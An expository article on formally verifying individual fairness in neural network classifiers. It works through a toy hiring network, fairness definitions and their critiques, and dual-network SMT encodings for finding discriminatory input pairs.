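# Checking trained neural networks for individual fairness: how the input space is searched, and why the search scales poorly

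## What it means to check a trained network for fairness

A lender has trained a neural network to sort loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. The application form records each applicant's sex, and the lender wants to know whether changing only the recorded sex would change the decision for any applicant, real or possible. Fairness verification tries to answer such questions with a proof. A program called a verifier takes the trained network, the attribute that should not matter (the protected attribute), and the ranges of values that all the attributes may take (together, the input domain). It searches the domain for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and get different decisions. It may find such a violating pair, or counterexample, or prove that none exists, but it often runs out of time or memory first and gives no answer.

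### A small network, worked by hand

Most of the networks in this literature are fully connected networks with ReLU units. The input layer takes one number for each attribute. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For a yes-or-no decision, the last layer is often a single unit, and the label depends on whether its value is above a threshold, usually zero.

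Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a toy hiring network that is small enough to work through on paper. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, sex x₂ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. It has two hidden units and one output, with no biases:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)
- o = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The applicant gets the job if o is above zero. Take a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience. Her hidden values are 5.6 and 1.0, so o = 0.12 and the network accepts her. For a man with the same score and experience they are 6.1 and 1.7, so o = −0.48 and the network rejects him. That is a violating pair. With five years of experience in place of three, the outputs are −0.2 and −0.8, and the network rejects both. This counts as fair treatment, because the property asks only that the two labels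 match. (It is odd that two more years of experience cost the woman the job. But that is a different complaint.)

The domain contains 60 possible people, who form 30 pairs. Checking every pair with these weights finds six violations. In all six, the interview score is 1 or 2, and the woman gets the job and the man does not.

The example also shows why reading the weights is not enough to tell whether a network is fair. When h₂ is above zero, the output is 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.16x₃, and being a man lowers it by 0.6. When h₂ is zero, the output is 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.24x₃, and being a man raises it by 0.1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its output follows a linear formula on each part of the input domain, and a large network can have an enormous number of these formulas.

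Post-hoc verification starts after training, when the network's weights are fixed. The verifier reads the weights, which is called white-box access, but does not change them. It also does not need the training data. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) stress this advantage in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, since such data is often proprietary. Verification gives guarantees but, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out, it does not make the model fairer.

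### The four datasets

The networks being checked work on tabular data, with one row per person and one column per attribute. Categories such as occupation are coded as numbers. Nearly all the examples come from four public datasets. The table shows the versions that Kim and colleagues used.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Records | Attributes | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
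| Adult | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | 32,561 | 13 | sex |
| German Credit | whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 20 | age |
| Bank Marketing | whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit | about 45,000 | 16 | age |
| COMPAS | the risk that a defendant will reoffend | 6,172 | 6 | race |

Adult comes from the 1994 US census. The full version, listed in the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *Adult* (1996), has 48,842 records and 14 attributes. Bank Marketing covers a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns. COMPAS is named after a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and the news organization ProPublica compiled the data to examine that tool. ProPublica's two-year file has 53 columns, according to the case study *Predicting Crime*, so a network with six inputs uses a small part of it.

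Two of the four datasets have known defects. In German Credit, sex appears only inside a combined attribute for sex and marital status. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, warns that sex cannot be recovered from this attribute, because single men and women who are not single share one code. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), one of the main works on verifying these networks, reports German Credit results with sex as the protected attribute, but those results are about the coded column and only loosely about men and women. In COMPAS, the defect is in the outcome data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, and so kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. These defects affect what a network learns and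 what its inputs mean, but they cannot make a proof about the network false, because the proof concerns the network's arithmetic.

### Individual fairness and group fairness

The lender's question is about individual fairness. Much public argument about biased algorithms is instead about group fairness, which compares rates between groups, such as how often the network approves men and women or makes errors about them. A network can do well on one kind of fairness and badly on the other.

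Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan. In each group, 50 people have a high income and a short employment record, and the other 50 have a low income and a long employment record. The network approves women with high incomes and men with long employment records, so it approves 50 women and 50 men, which is the same rate for both groups. Yet all 200 applicants would get the opposite decision if only their recorded sex were changed.

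Suppose instead that the network ignores sex and approves anyone with a high income, which 80 of the men but only 30 of the women have. No violating pair exists, but the network approves 80% of the men and 30% of the women. Any network with no input for sex passes the individual test trivially. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues warn that leaving the attribute out does not solve the fairness problem, since other inputs can stand in for it, as a zip code can for race.

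Biswas and Rajan describe group fairness as an average-case property and individual fairness as a worst-case one. An approval rate averages over many people, so opposite wrongs can cancel, as they did in the first example, but a single bad pair anywhere in the domain violates individual fairness. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020), which introduced the first technique for verifying individual fairness (for simpler models than neural networks), concluded from this difference that existing methods for group fairness could not be reused. A group rate depends on how common each kind of applicant is, so a verifier of group fairness has to reason about a population, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. A verifier of individual fairness needs only the permitted range of each attribute, so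 an applicant who will never appear counts as much as a common one.

### Testing and verification

The obvious way to look for a violating pair is testing, which means generating an applicant, changing the recorded sex, running the network on both versions and comparing the labels. This takes little computation and requires no access to the weights, and a violating pair found this way is as valid as one found by a verifier. Test generators can also do better than random guessing, for instance by following the network's gradients towards inputs where the label is close to changing.

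Test results are harder to interpret when they show no violations. In the hiring network, one pair in five is a violation, yet someone who tries five of the thirty pairs at random has about a 30% chance of seeing none. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) say that their own test generator often cannot establish that a model is fair, however many samples it has tried without finding discrimination.

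With thirty pairs, one can test them all, and the tests then amount to a proof. This is impractical on real data. Kim and colleagues put the input domain of a German Credit network at over 435 trillion possible individuals. Testing them all at a million per second would take nearly fourteen years, and if any attribute can take arbitrary real values, the number of possible individuals is infinite.

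Verification avoids this by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once. In the hiring network, the lowest output among applicants with an interview score of 3 or more is 0.4, for a man with a score of 3 and five years of experience. Every such applicant therefore gets the job, whether a man or a woman, so no violating pair can exist among them. This short calculation rules out violations in eighteen pairs, and it would still hold if scores and years could be fractions. Actual verifiers have to produce such arguments automatically for networks with dozens to thousands of hidden units.

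Vidal and Ferry make the same distinction. Auditing searches for a witness, meaning an input or a pair of inputs that breaks the criterion, while verification tries to prove that no witness exists within a stated domain. They add that the size of modern models pushes auditors towards heuristics, and that the methods able to produce certificates are typically limited in the size of model they can handle.

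### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier's reliability depends on two properties, soundness and completeness. It is sound if it never declares a part of the domain fair when that part contains a violating pair. It is complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no, given enough time and memory. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "don't know" to every question is sound. A program that declares a network fair after a thousand clean tests is unsound, because it may have missed a violating pair. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute limits guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network, but these limits may be too loose to settle the question. *FAME* (2026) describes the outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it.

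Exact methods often hand the question to an SMT solver (for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. The constraints describe a violation: two inputs inside the domain, equal in everything but the protected attribute, with different labels. The solver then has three possible results:

- SAT: some pair of inputs satisfies the constraints, and the solver returns it. The network is unfair.
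- UNSAT: no pair satisfies them. The network is fair on the domain that the constraints describe.
- Unknown: the solver stopped without an answer, usually because it reached its time limit.

"Satisfiable" means that the description of a violation can be satisfied, so the network can violate fairness. Newcomers tend to reverse the first two because "satisfiable" sounds like good news.

Anyone can check a SAT result by running the network on the two inputs, but there is no equally simple check for an UNSAT result, so the user has to trust the solver. The rules of the field's annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), reflect this difference. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools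 disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reported a violation, and the organizers run its counterexample through the network.

An unknown result is no evidence of fairness, so Huang and colleagues report any run that hits its time limit as inconclusive, even if it found no violation before stopping.

Rounding complicates both SAT and UNSAT results. One of the six violating pairs in the hiring network is a woman and a man who each have a score of 1 and no experience. In exact arithmetic, her output is 0.4 and his is zero, which is not above the threshold, so the network accepts her and rejects him. In standard double-precision arithmetic, with the terms added in the order of the attributes, 0.7 − 0.2 comes out slightly below 0.5. His output becomes about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the network accepts him too, and the pair is no longer a violation.

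Borderline cases like this one led the competition's organizers to tighten their rules in 2026. A counterexample's inputs must now satisfy the specification exactly. If its outputs meet the specification only to within 10⁻⁴, it still earns points but can no longer refute another tool's proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) goes further, presenting a network whose labels flip in one deployment environment even though the theoretical network behaves properly. So a proof about the theoretical network may not hold for the one the lender runs.

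## The fairness property and what a certificate says

The property that most of these verifiers check fits on one line. Let f be the network's decision, s the protected attribute (or several of them together), S the set of values that s can take, and x all the other attributes, which range over a domain X. The network is individually fair if

for every x in X and all s, s′ in S: f(x, s) = f(x, s′).

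*Correct-By-Construction* states the property in this form. A violating pair is then two inputs, (x, s) and (x, s′), with f(x, s) ≠ f(x, s′).

With several protected attributes, separate certificates add up. Suppose that changing only the recorded sex never changes a label, and that changing only the recorded race never does either. Then changing both cannot change it, because one can change sex first and race second, and the label stays the same at each step. (The person in the middle has to lie inside the domain. A domain that sets a separate range for each attribute always contains that person.)

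### Where the definition comes from

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned an old principle, that similar people should receive similar treatment, into a mathematical condition. Their classifier M may be random, so it assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. A function d gives the distance between two people for the task at hand. For lending, two applicants of similar creditworthiness would be close together. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

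D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. This is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that outcomes may differ by no more than the people do. If D is the total variation distance and two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points.

The basic property is the special case in which d is 0 for two people who differ only in protected attributes and 1 for every other pair. Pairs at distance 0 must get equal outcomes, and pairs at distance 1 are unconstrained because total variation never exceeds 1.

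Verifiers adopted a version closer to the one in *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which approaches the subject from software testing. The paper calls a program fair with respect to a characteristic if changing that characteristic never changes the output. Its causal discrimination score is the fraction of inputs for which such a change does alter the output. In the hiring network of the previous section, 12 of the 60 possible people belong to a violating pair, so the score is 0.2. The basic property holds when the score is zero. "Causal" refers to an experiment in which one runs the program, changes one input, and runs it again. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, describes the condition of Dwork and colleagues as a generalization of causal discrimination.

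Galhotra and colleagues also prove that, when every possible input is counted once, the gap in approval rates between groups can never exceed the causal discrimination score. A network that passes the basic property must therefore approve men and women at the same rate over all possible inputs, where every income occurs equally often with each sex. Real applicants are not distributed this way, so the network in the previous section can ignore sex and still approve 80% of the men and 30% of the women. They use the term apparent discrimination for what one measures on a partial domain, such as a set of real applicants. Their example is the software Amazon used to choose areas for free same-day delivery in 2016. It did not explicitly consider race, but it left out minority neighborhoods, often when it included every neighborhood around them.

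### Relaxed, targeted and graded versions

Biswas and Rajan point out that the basic property can be too weak, because it compares only people who match exactly in every unprotected attribute. Their ε-fairness gives each unprotected attribute i a tolerance εᵢ. A pair violates it if the two people differ in a protected attribute, differ by at most εᵢ in each unprotected attribute i, and get different labels. With an age tolerance of five years, a 30-year-old woman can be compared with a 34-year-old man.

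Their targeted fairness instead restricts the check to part of the domain, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each attribute. For example, a developer might check fairness only for loan applicants in sales who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week.

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) defines two inputs as similar if they differ by at most δᵢ in each attribute i, and requires similar inputs to get the same label. Setting δᵢ to zero for the unprotected attributes and to the full range for the protected ones gives the basic property, that inputs differing only in protected attributes get the same label.

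All of these definitions compare labels. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, compare scores, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will repay. Their ε-δ form requires that

whenever d(x′, x″) ≤ ε, |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ,

where f is now the score and d a chosen distance between people. Instead of fixing δ, they compute the largest score difference between any two people within ε of each other, which can then be compared with whatever δ a user finds tolerable.

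Three invented networks show how the versions differ. Each takes an applicant's sex and income (from $0 to $90,000) as input and approves the loan if the score is above 0.5.

- Network A's score is the income divided by $100,000.
- Network B's score is the same, plus 0.02 for men.
- Network C gives every woman 0.6 and every man 0.9.

| | Basic property | ε-fairness, incomes within $1,000 | ε-δ form, incomes within $1,000, δ = 0.05 | Targeted at incomes of $60,000 or more |
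|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| B | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| C | passes | passes | fails | passes |

Network A fails ε-fairness because it refuses a woman who earns $50,000 and approves a man who earns $50,500. Network B fails the basic property at $49,000, where a woman scores 0.49 and a man 0.51, but the scores of any two people whose incomes are within $1,000 of each other differ by at most 0.03. Network C approves everyone, so it passes any fairness test that compares only labels, although its scores differ by 0.3.

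Among the label versions, ε-fairness implies the basic property, which implies targeted fairness on any part of the domain, and neither implication can be reversed. The ε-δ form implies the basic property when δ = 0 and the distance ignores the protected attribute, because equal scores give equal labels. When δ is above zero, the ε-δ form neither implies the basic property nor follows from it.

On a domain with a separate range for each attribute, fairness under Khedr and Shoukry's definition of closeness is equivalent to ε-fairness, even though it also compares two women with each other. If two women within the tolerance got different labels, a man with the first woman's other attributes would be within the tolerance of both. His label would have to differ from at least one of theirs, which would violate ε-fairness.

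If a network is ε-fair on its whole domain with an age tolerance of five years, its label cannot depend on age at all. A 30-year-old and a 35-year-old who are otherwise alike must get the same label, as must a 35-year-old and a 40-year-old, and so on to the end of the range. The same is true of any attribute whose tolerance spans the gap between neighboring values, and of any real-valued attribute with a tolerance above zero. If every attribute has such a tolerance, only a network that gives everyone the same label can be ε-fair.

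A network can still be useful under this restriction. Khedr and Shoukry trained one on the Adult dataset to meet a version of the property with tolerances on numerical attributes. It passed the check in every part of the domain and classified 82.34% of the test data correctly, compared with 84.55% for an ordinarily trained network. By the argument above, its labels could hardly vary with the attributes that had a tolerance, so it must have relied largely on categorical attributes.

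The ε-δ form avoids the problem because it allows small differences in score, which can add up. If each five-year difference in age may change the score by up to 0.05, the scores of a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old can still differ by up to 0.3.

### One input, a neighborhood or the whole domain

All these properties are global, meaning they cover every pair in the domain. Two local questions resemble them but are much easier to answer.

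Kim and colleagues separately define individual fairness for a given input, which concerns whether the network treats a particular applicant fairly. The input x is fixed, and only the protected attribute varies. If that attribute is sex, with two recorded values, a single test is enough to check this. The global property holds exactly when this local property holds at every input in the domain.

The other is robustness, the property that most neural network verifiers were built to prove. A network is robust at an input x₀ if every input within a small distance of x₀ gets the same label. Here too one of the two inputs is fixed, whereas a fairness verifier has to let both inputs range over the domain. Widening the neighborhood does not give fairness either because, as Kim and colleagues note, a neighborhood as large as the domain would require the same label for every input, whereas fairness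 compares labels only within pairs.

Khedr and Shoukry measured how misleading local results can be. They trained four networks on the Adult dataset to be fair around the training data, each with a different tolerance, and then checked them locally and globally.

| Tolerance | Certified locally | Certified globally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100.00% | 65.98% |
| 0.05 | 81.42% | 6.40% |
| 0.07 | 100.00% | 57.39% |
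| 0.10 | 99.95% | 66.35% |

The global figure is the share of regions with no violating pair, so one such pair is enough to fail a whole region, and the local figure counts something different. Even so, two of the networks had no violations near the training data and many farther away.

### Changing the record and changing the person

The basic property compares applicants who differ in sex but have the same occupation, income and working hours. Had an applicant been born a different sex, however, these might have been different too. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) allows them to change along with sex.

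Their definition needs a causal model, which consists of unobserved background factors U, the observed attributes, and equations for how each attribute depends on its causes. To ask what would have happened to a person with protected attribute a and other attributes x, one first infers the background factors from what is known about her. One then sets the protected attribute to another value a′, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The predictor is counterfactually fair if its output has the same distribution in both worlds:

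P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a) for every y and every possible a′,

where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction after the change.

Their car insurance example shows that this can conflict with the basic property. An insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but cannot observe aggressiveness. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let u be a driver's aggressiveness, let a be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let the preference for red be x = u + a.

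A network that predicts risk from x alone satisfies the basic property, since it does not use a. But a group member with u = 0 has x = 1 and a predicted risk of 1. Outside the group, the same driver would have had x = 0 and a predicted risk of 0, so the network is counterfactually unfair.

A second network predicts x − a, which equals u. Its prediction depends only on aggressiveness, so it is counterfactually fair. But when a verifier holds x at 1 and changes a from 1 to 0, the predicted risk rises from 0 to 1, and if the threshold lies in between, the verifier reports a violating pair. The first network passes the verifier's check but is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model an ordinary regression on both color and race yields the second predictor, so deleting race from the data can introduce unfairness.

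Kim and colleagues describe the basic property as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. That is accurate only if the protected attribute influences none of the other inputs, so that changing it in the record has the same effect on the inputs as changing it in the person.

### Networks that pass too easily

A network that refuses every applicant has no violating pair. *Correct-By-Construction* uses a constant network of this kind to prove that fair networks always exist, since setting all weights to zero and the biases to a constant gives everyone the same output. Dwork and colleagues note that a constant classifier satisfies their condition whatever the distance function. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher treats the case as an objection to individual fairness itself. In his example, a system recommends that a college reject every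 application. It treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded can rightly complain. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) attributes this problem to individual fairness leaving out half of comparative justice, which also requires that dissimilar cases be treated differently.

This problem is easy to detect in practice. Khedr and Shoukry report each network's accuracy and share of positive decisions alongside its certified fairness. On a dataset about law students, training for the relaxed property raised certified fairness from 6.87% to 51.87%, but the share of positive decisions fell from 21.51% to 9.10% and accuracy fell from 87.60% to 79.92%. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the network giving more people the same label.

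Proxies are harder to handle, because a network that never receives the protected attribute passes even if it bases its decisions on postcode. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. They give redlining as its best-known form, where financial services are denied to whole neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color. They add that once months of a person's online activity have been recorded, deleting the entry for their sex or sexual orientation hides very little. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls it "too permissive" to count people as similar only when all their unprotected attributes match.

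A stronger form of the objection is that a certificate guarantees nothing beyond what deleting the column for recorded sex would guarantee. If a network passes the basic property, it gives the same labels as a copy in which recorded sex is fixed at one value. Such a copy is easy to build, and we would know it passes without running a verifier.

That is true of the guarantee, but verification is still useful. Auditors and regulators often have to judge a network that they didn't build and can't change. Fixing the attribute also changes decisions, and the verifier shows whether the fix is needed and for which applicants. There are also good reasons to use the attribute in some networks. The second insurance network can't correct for car color without it, and doctors use sex and race in some screening decisions. Galhotra and colleagues say that discrimination in their sense is not necessarily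 bad, and that their tool is meant to let developers know about it.

Still, a certificate for the basic property is no evidence against proxy discrimination. Dwork and colleagues proved that their individual fairness condition forces equal outcome rates for two groups only if the groups are close in earthmover distance, which is roughly the effort of rearranging one group's members until they match the other's. Under the basic property, any two people with different incomes are as far apart as possible. Two groups with different incomes are therefore also far apart, and the network may treat them very differently.

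### What a stronger property costs

One response is to relax the definition of similarity, as ε-fairness does. This catches a proxy only if the user gives the proxy a tolerance. Postcodes have no natural scale for measuring small differences, so the tolerance would have to cover all postcodes, and the network would have to ignore postcode entirely. This effectively makes postcode a protected attribute. That choice is coherent, but it discards any legitimate information postcode carries, and someone has to suspect the proxy first.

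A second response is to learn from data which differences should not count. Benussi and colleagues do this with a Mahalanobis distance,

d(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)),

where the matrix S determines how much each combination of differences matters. To find S, they train a simple model to predict the protected attribute, say race, from the other attributes. The model's weights give the directions in which those attributes reveal race, and they choose S so that differences along these directions count for nothing.

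Suppose there are two unprotected attributes and race shows up along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Two people who differ by 4 in the first attribute and 3 in the second are at distance 0, because their whole difference lies along that direction. Two people who differ by 3 and −4 are at distance 5. The network has to give the first pair nearly the same score, even though their records differ.

Networks that pass the basic property by default do not automatically pass this version. Benussi and colleagues trained networks on four datasets without the main sensitive attributes. With ε at 0.25, their computed upper bound on the score difference exceeded 0.5 for every network. Two scores that far apart fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold, so the bounds gave no useful guarantee, but they do not prove that every network has such a pair.

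The drawback is that the certificate now depends on the distance. A linear model finds only linear proxies, and it also removes legitimate information that predicts race, as income often does. Learning S also requires data.

It is also unclear whether a correct distance exists to be learned. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people "an essentially contested construct", with several competing meanings that depend on context. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) warns that in many realistic settings the proper distance will not be a simple function of the recorded attributes. This matters especially for verification, because a verifier can work only with a formula over the network's inputs. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) found it unclear whether individual notions of fairness could be made practical. Dwork and colleagues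 had anticipated part of the difficulty and proposed that a regulator or a civil rights organization should set the distance, which should be public and open to revision. Their proposal assigns responsibility for the choice but does not determine which distance is correct.

Causal models are the third way to deal with proxies. They can distinguish a preference for red cars that comes from aggressiveness from one that comes from group membership. A distance over the recorded attributes cannot do this by itself. But the user has to specify how every relevant attribute arises, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Their simplest method uses only attributes that the protected attribute does not influence. Few of the usual inputs to a credit decision would qualify in a society where race affects schooling, work and housing.

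Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, question whether the causal approach makes sense for race and gender. Asking whether Nora would have received the loan had she not been Latina means imagining a person who is Nora in every other respect. They argue that this can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are, and that these categories often cannot be varied as the method requires. They build on the work of the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that the counterfactual model is wrong for detecting discrimination in both law and social science.

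The basic property partly avoids this criticism, because changing a coded entry from 0 to 1 is a well-defined operation, whatever race or sex may be. But it does so only if one reads the certificate literally, as a statement about entries in a form. A lender who concludes that a rejected woman would also have been rejected as a man is making a claim about a person, and needs to defend the assumption that the rest of her form would have been the same.

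### Whether this is fairness

Fleisher raises four problems for individual fairness as a definition of fairness. First, treating similar people similarly is not sufficient for fairness, since a college that rejects every applicant also does this. Second, the people who judge similarity may pass on their own implicit biases. Third, applying the method requires prior moral judgments, so it cannot be the source of those judgments. Fourth, when the relevant values cannot be weighed against each other, there is no single measure of distance between people.

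The second and fourth problems concern distances, so they hardly apply to the basic property, which compares only people whose recorded attributes are identical except for the protected one. The first and third apply in full, the third because someone has to decide which attributes deserve protection and which others the network may use. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several for reducing algorithmic bias, and that seems right for the verified version too.

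*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) objects to the word "individual" in "individual fairness". In the tradition of individual justice, a decision-maker must assess each case on its own facts, including facts that were not recorded. A trained network gives the same outcome to everyone with the same recorded attributes, so a certificate shows that it applies a rule consistently, which is less than individual justice requires. But the same objection applies to any fixed rule, including a paper scorecard.

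*What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, defines "individual" more modestly. It counts a notion of fairness as individual if the notion rests on comparisons and every failure yields finite evidence of unfairness. The basic property meets this standard because every failure yields a pair of inputs that violates it.

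## Searching over pairs of inputs with exact solvers

Most neural network verifiers check properties that a single input can violate. The user describes a set of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier looks for a permitted input that leads to a forbidden output. Individual fairness does not fit this form, because violating it takes a pair of inputs.

Giving a robustness verifier the whole domain as a single neighborhood does not help, because it would then search for any two applicants with different labels. In the hiring network, it would soon find two women with five years of experience, one with a score of 5 who gets the job and one with a score of 1 who does not. That pair answers the robustness query, but it does not show whether the network discriminates by sex, because both applicants are women.

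### Two copies of one network

The usual solution is to place two copies of the network side by side. The copies have the same weights and share the unprotected inputs, but each has its own protected input. A single input to the combined network then describes two people, so an ordinary verifier can find a violating pair by searching for an input that the two copies label differently.

Individual fairness is a hyperproperty, meaning a property that one can judge only by comparing several runs of a program. Researchers in program verification had already checked hyperproperties by merging two runs into one "product program", and Khedr and Shoukry applied this method to neural networks.

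Huang and colleagues give the construction in matrix form for their tool PyFair, which calls the result a dual network. Let p stand for the protected attributes, n for the unprotected ones, and p′ for a second setting of the protected ones. The first layer's weight matrix splits into the columns for protected attributes, W_P, and the columns for unprotected attributes, W_N. The dual network's first layer acts on (p, n, p′) and has the matrix

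```
[ W_P   W_N    0  ]
[  0    W_N   W_P ]
```

Every later layer, with weight matrix W, becomes

```
[ W   0 ]
[ 0   W ]
```

Each layer's biases appear twice, once for each copy. The zeros keep the copies from influencing each other. A final comparison outputs 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

For the hiring network, with the inputs in the order sex, score, years and second sex, the first layer is

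```
first copy,  h1:  [ 0.5    2.0   1.2   0   ]
first copy,  h2:  [ 0.7   -0.2   0.4   0   ]
second copy, h1:  [ 0      2.0   1.2   0.5 ]
second copy, h2:  [ 0     -0.2   0.4   0.7 ]
```

The input (0, 1, 3, 1) describes a woman and a man who each have a score of 1 and three years of experience. The two copies output 0.12 and −0.48, as before, so the comparison gives 1.

A short theorem justifies the construction. Let D be the set of valid inputs, and let D₂ contain every (p, n, p′) for which (p, n) and (p′, n) are both in D and p ≠ p′. The original network has a violating pair if and only if the dual network outputs 1 somewhere on D₂. This follows from the definitions, because a violating pair (p, n) and (p′, n) corresponds to a point of D₂ where the labels differ. Any tool that can decide whether the dual network outputs 1 somewhere on D₂ can therefore decide whether the original network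 is fair. Huang and colleagues add that "no violating pair found" counts as a proof only if the constraints describe the decision rule and the domain exactly and the search is exhaustive.

The product network of Khedr and Shoukry duplicates the unprotected inputs as well as the protected ones, and constrains the two values of attribute i to differ by at most δᵢ. For an Adult network with 13 attributes, one of them protected, this means 26 inputs instead of 14. The duplicated inputs let the verifier check versions of fairness that allow unprotected attributes to differ within a tolerance.

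Kim and colleagues ran α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, on a merged network of this kind, and it found violating pairs within seconds. A robustness verifier can therefore check fairness if it is given the right query. They were still dissatisfied because the verifier stops at the first violating pair and doesn't measure how much of the domain is fair. All 32 networks in their study had violations, so the trial also provides little evidence of how α-β-CROWN would perform on a fair network, where it would have to rule out every pair.

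### The hiring network as a query

The table lists the hiring network's output for the woman and then the man in each of the 30 pairs. An output above zero means a job offer, and the six violating pairs are in bold.

| Score | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40 / 0** | **0.44 / −0.16** | **0.28 / −0.32** | **0.12 / −0.48** | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.20 / −0.80 |
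| 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.12 | **0.56 / −0.04** | **0.40 / −0.20** |
| 3 | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.48 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 0.72 | 1.16 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.60 / 1.70 | 1.84 / 1.64 | 2.08 / 1.48 | 1.92 / 1.32 | 1.76 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 / 2.10 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 2.48 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.36 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.60 |

An exact solver gets the same result without filling in the table. Let a be the score and c the years of experience, with the woman in the first copy and the man in the second. The first hidden unit is always on (above zero) in both copies, but the second unit, h₂, can be on or off in each, which gives four cases.

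- **Off for both.** The woman's output is 0.4a + 0.24c and the man's is 0.4a + 0.24c + 0.1. Both are always positive, so there is no violation.
- **Off for her, on for him.** Her output is again 0.4a + 0.24c, which is positive. His is 0.6a − 0.6 − 0.16c. Her unit is off only if c is at most a/2, and under that condition his output can reach zero or below only if a is less than about 1.15. The only whole-number solution is a score of 1 and no experience.
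- **On for both.** Her output is 0.6a − 0.16c, and his is exactly 0.6 lower. A violation requires 0.6a − 0.16c to be above 0 and at most 0.6. Five pairs satisfy this.
- **On for her, off for him.** The input to his h₂ is always 0.7 higher than the input to hers, so this case is impossible.

The cases replace 30 separate tests with a few linear inequalities, and the number of inequalities would stay the same if scores ran from 1 to 5,000. A solver would stop at the first pair it found, so to list all six, the user would have to exclude each pair it finds and rerun the query.

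### Getting the query right

The solver works only with the constraints it receives, so these also have to describe which inputs are possible. Huang and colleagues list what this requires:

- Each continuous attribute needs a lower and an upper limit.
- Each whole-number or categorical attribute needs a finite set of allowed values.
- If a category has several columns, one for each possible value (one-hot encoding), exactly one of them must equal 1.
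- If the network receives rescaled attributes, the constraints have to use the same scale.
- If there are several protected attributes, at least one of them must differ between the two people.

Suppose a user of the hiring network checks only applicants with a score of 1 and more than three years of experience. Experience is recorded in whole years, so these applicants have four or five. The network rejects them all, so this part of the domain is fair. If the constraints allow fractions, the solver can return a woman and a man with 3.5 years of experience. Their outputs are 0.04 and −0.56, so they form a violating pair, but the data could never contain them.

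Leaving out a constraint enlarges the domain. A proof of fairness still holds, because it covers more people than it needs to, but a violating pair may be spurious. Wrongly adding a constraint is more dangerous, because it can exclude real violations and produce a false proof of fairness.

The query should require one output above zero and the other at most zero, because the hiring network rejects an applicant whose output is exactly zero. If the query instead requires the second output to be strictly below zero, it misses the pair with a score of 1 and no experience. On the full domain this mistake does no harm, since the solver can still find one of the other five pairs. On the part of the domain where nobody has any experience, however, the missed pair is the only violation. The solver would return UNSAT, and the user would wrongly conclude that the network treats inexperienced women and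 men alike.

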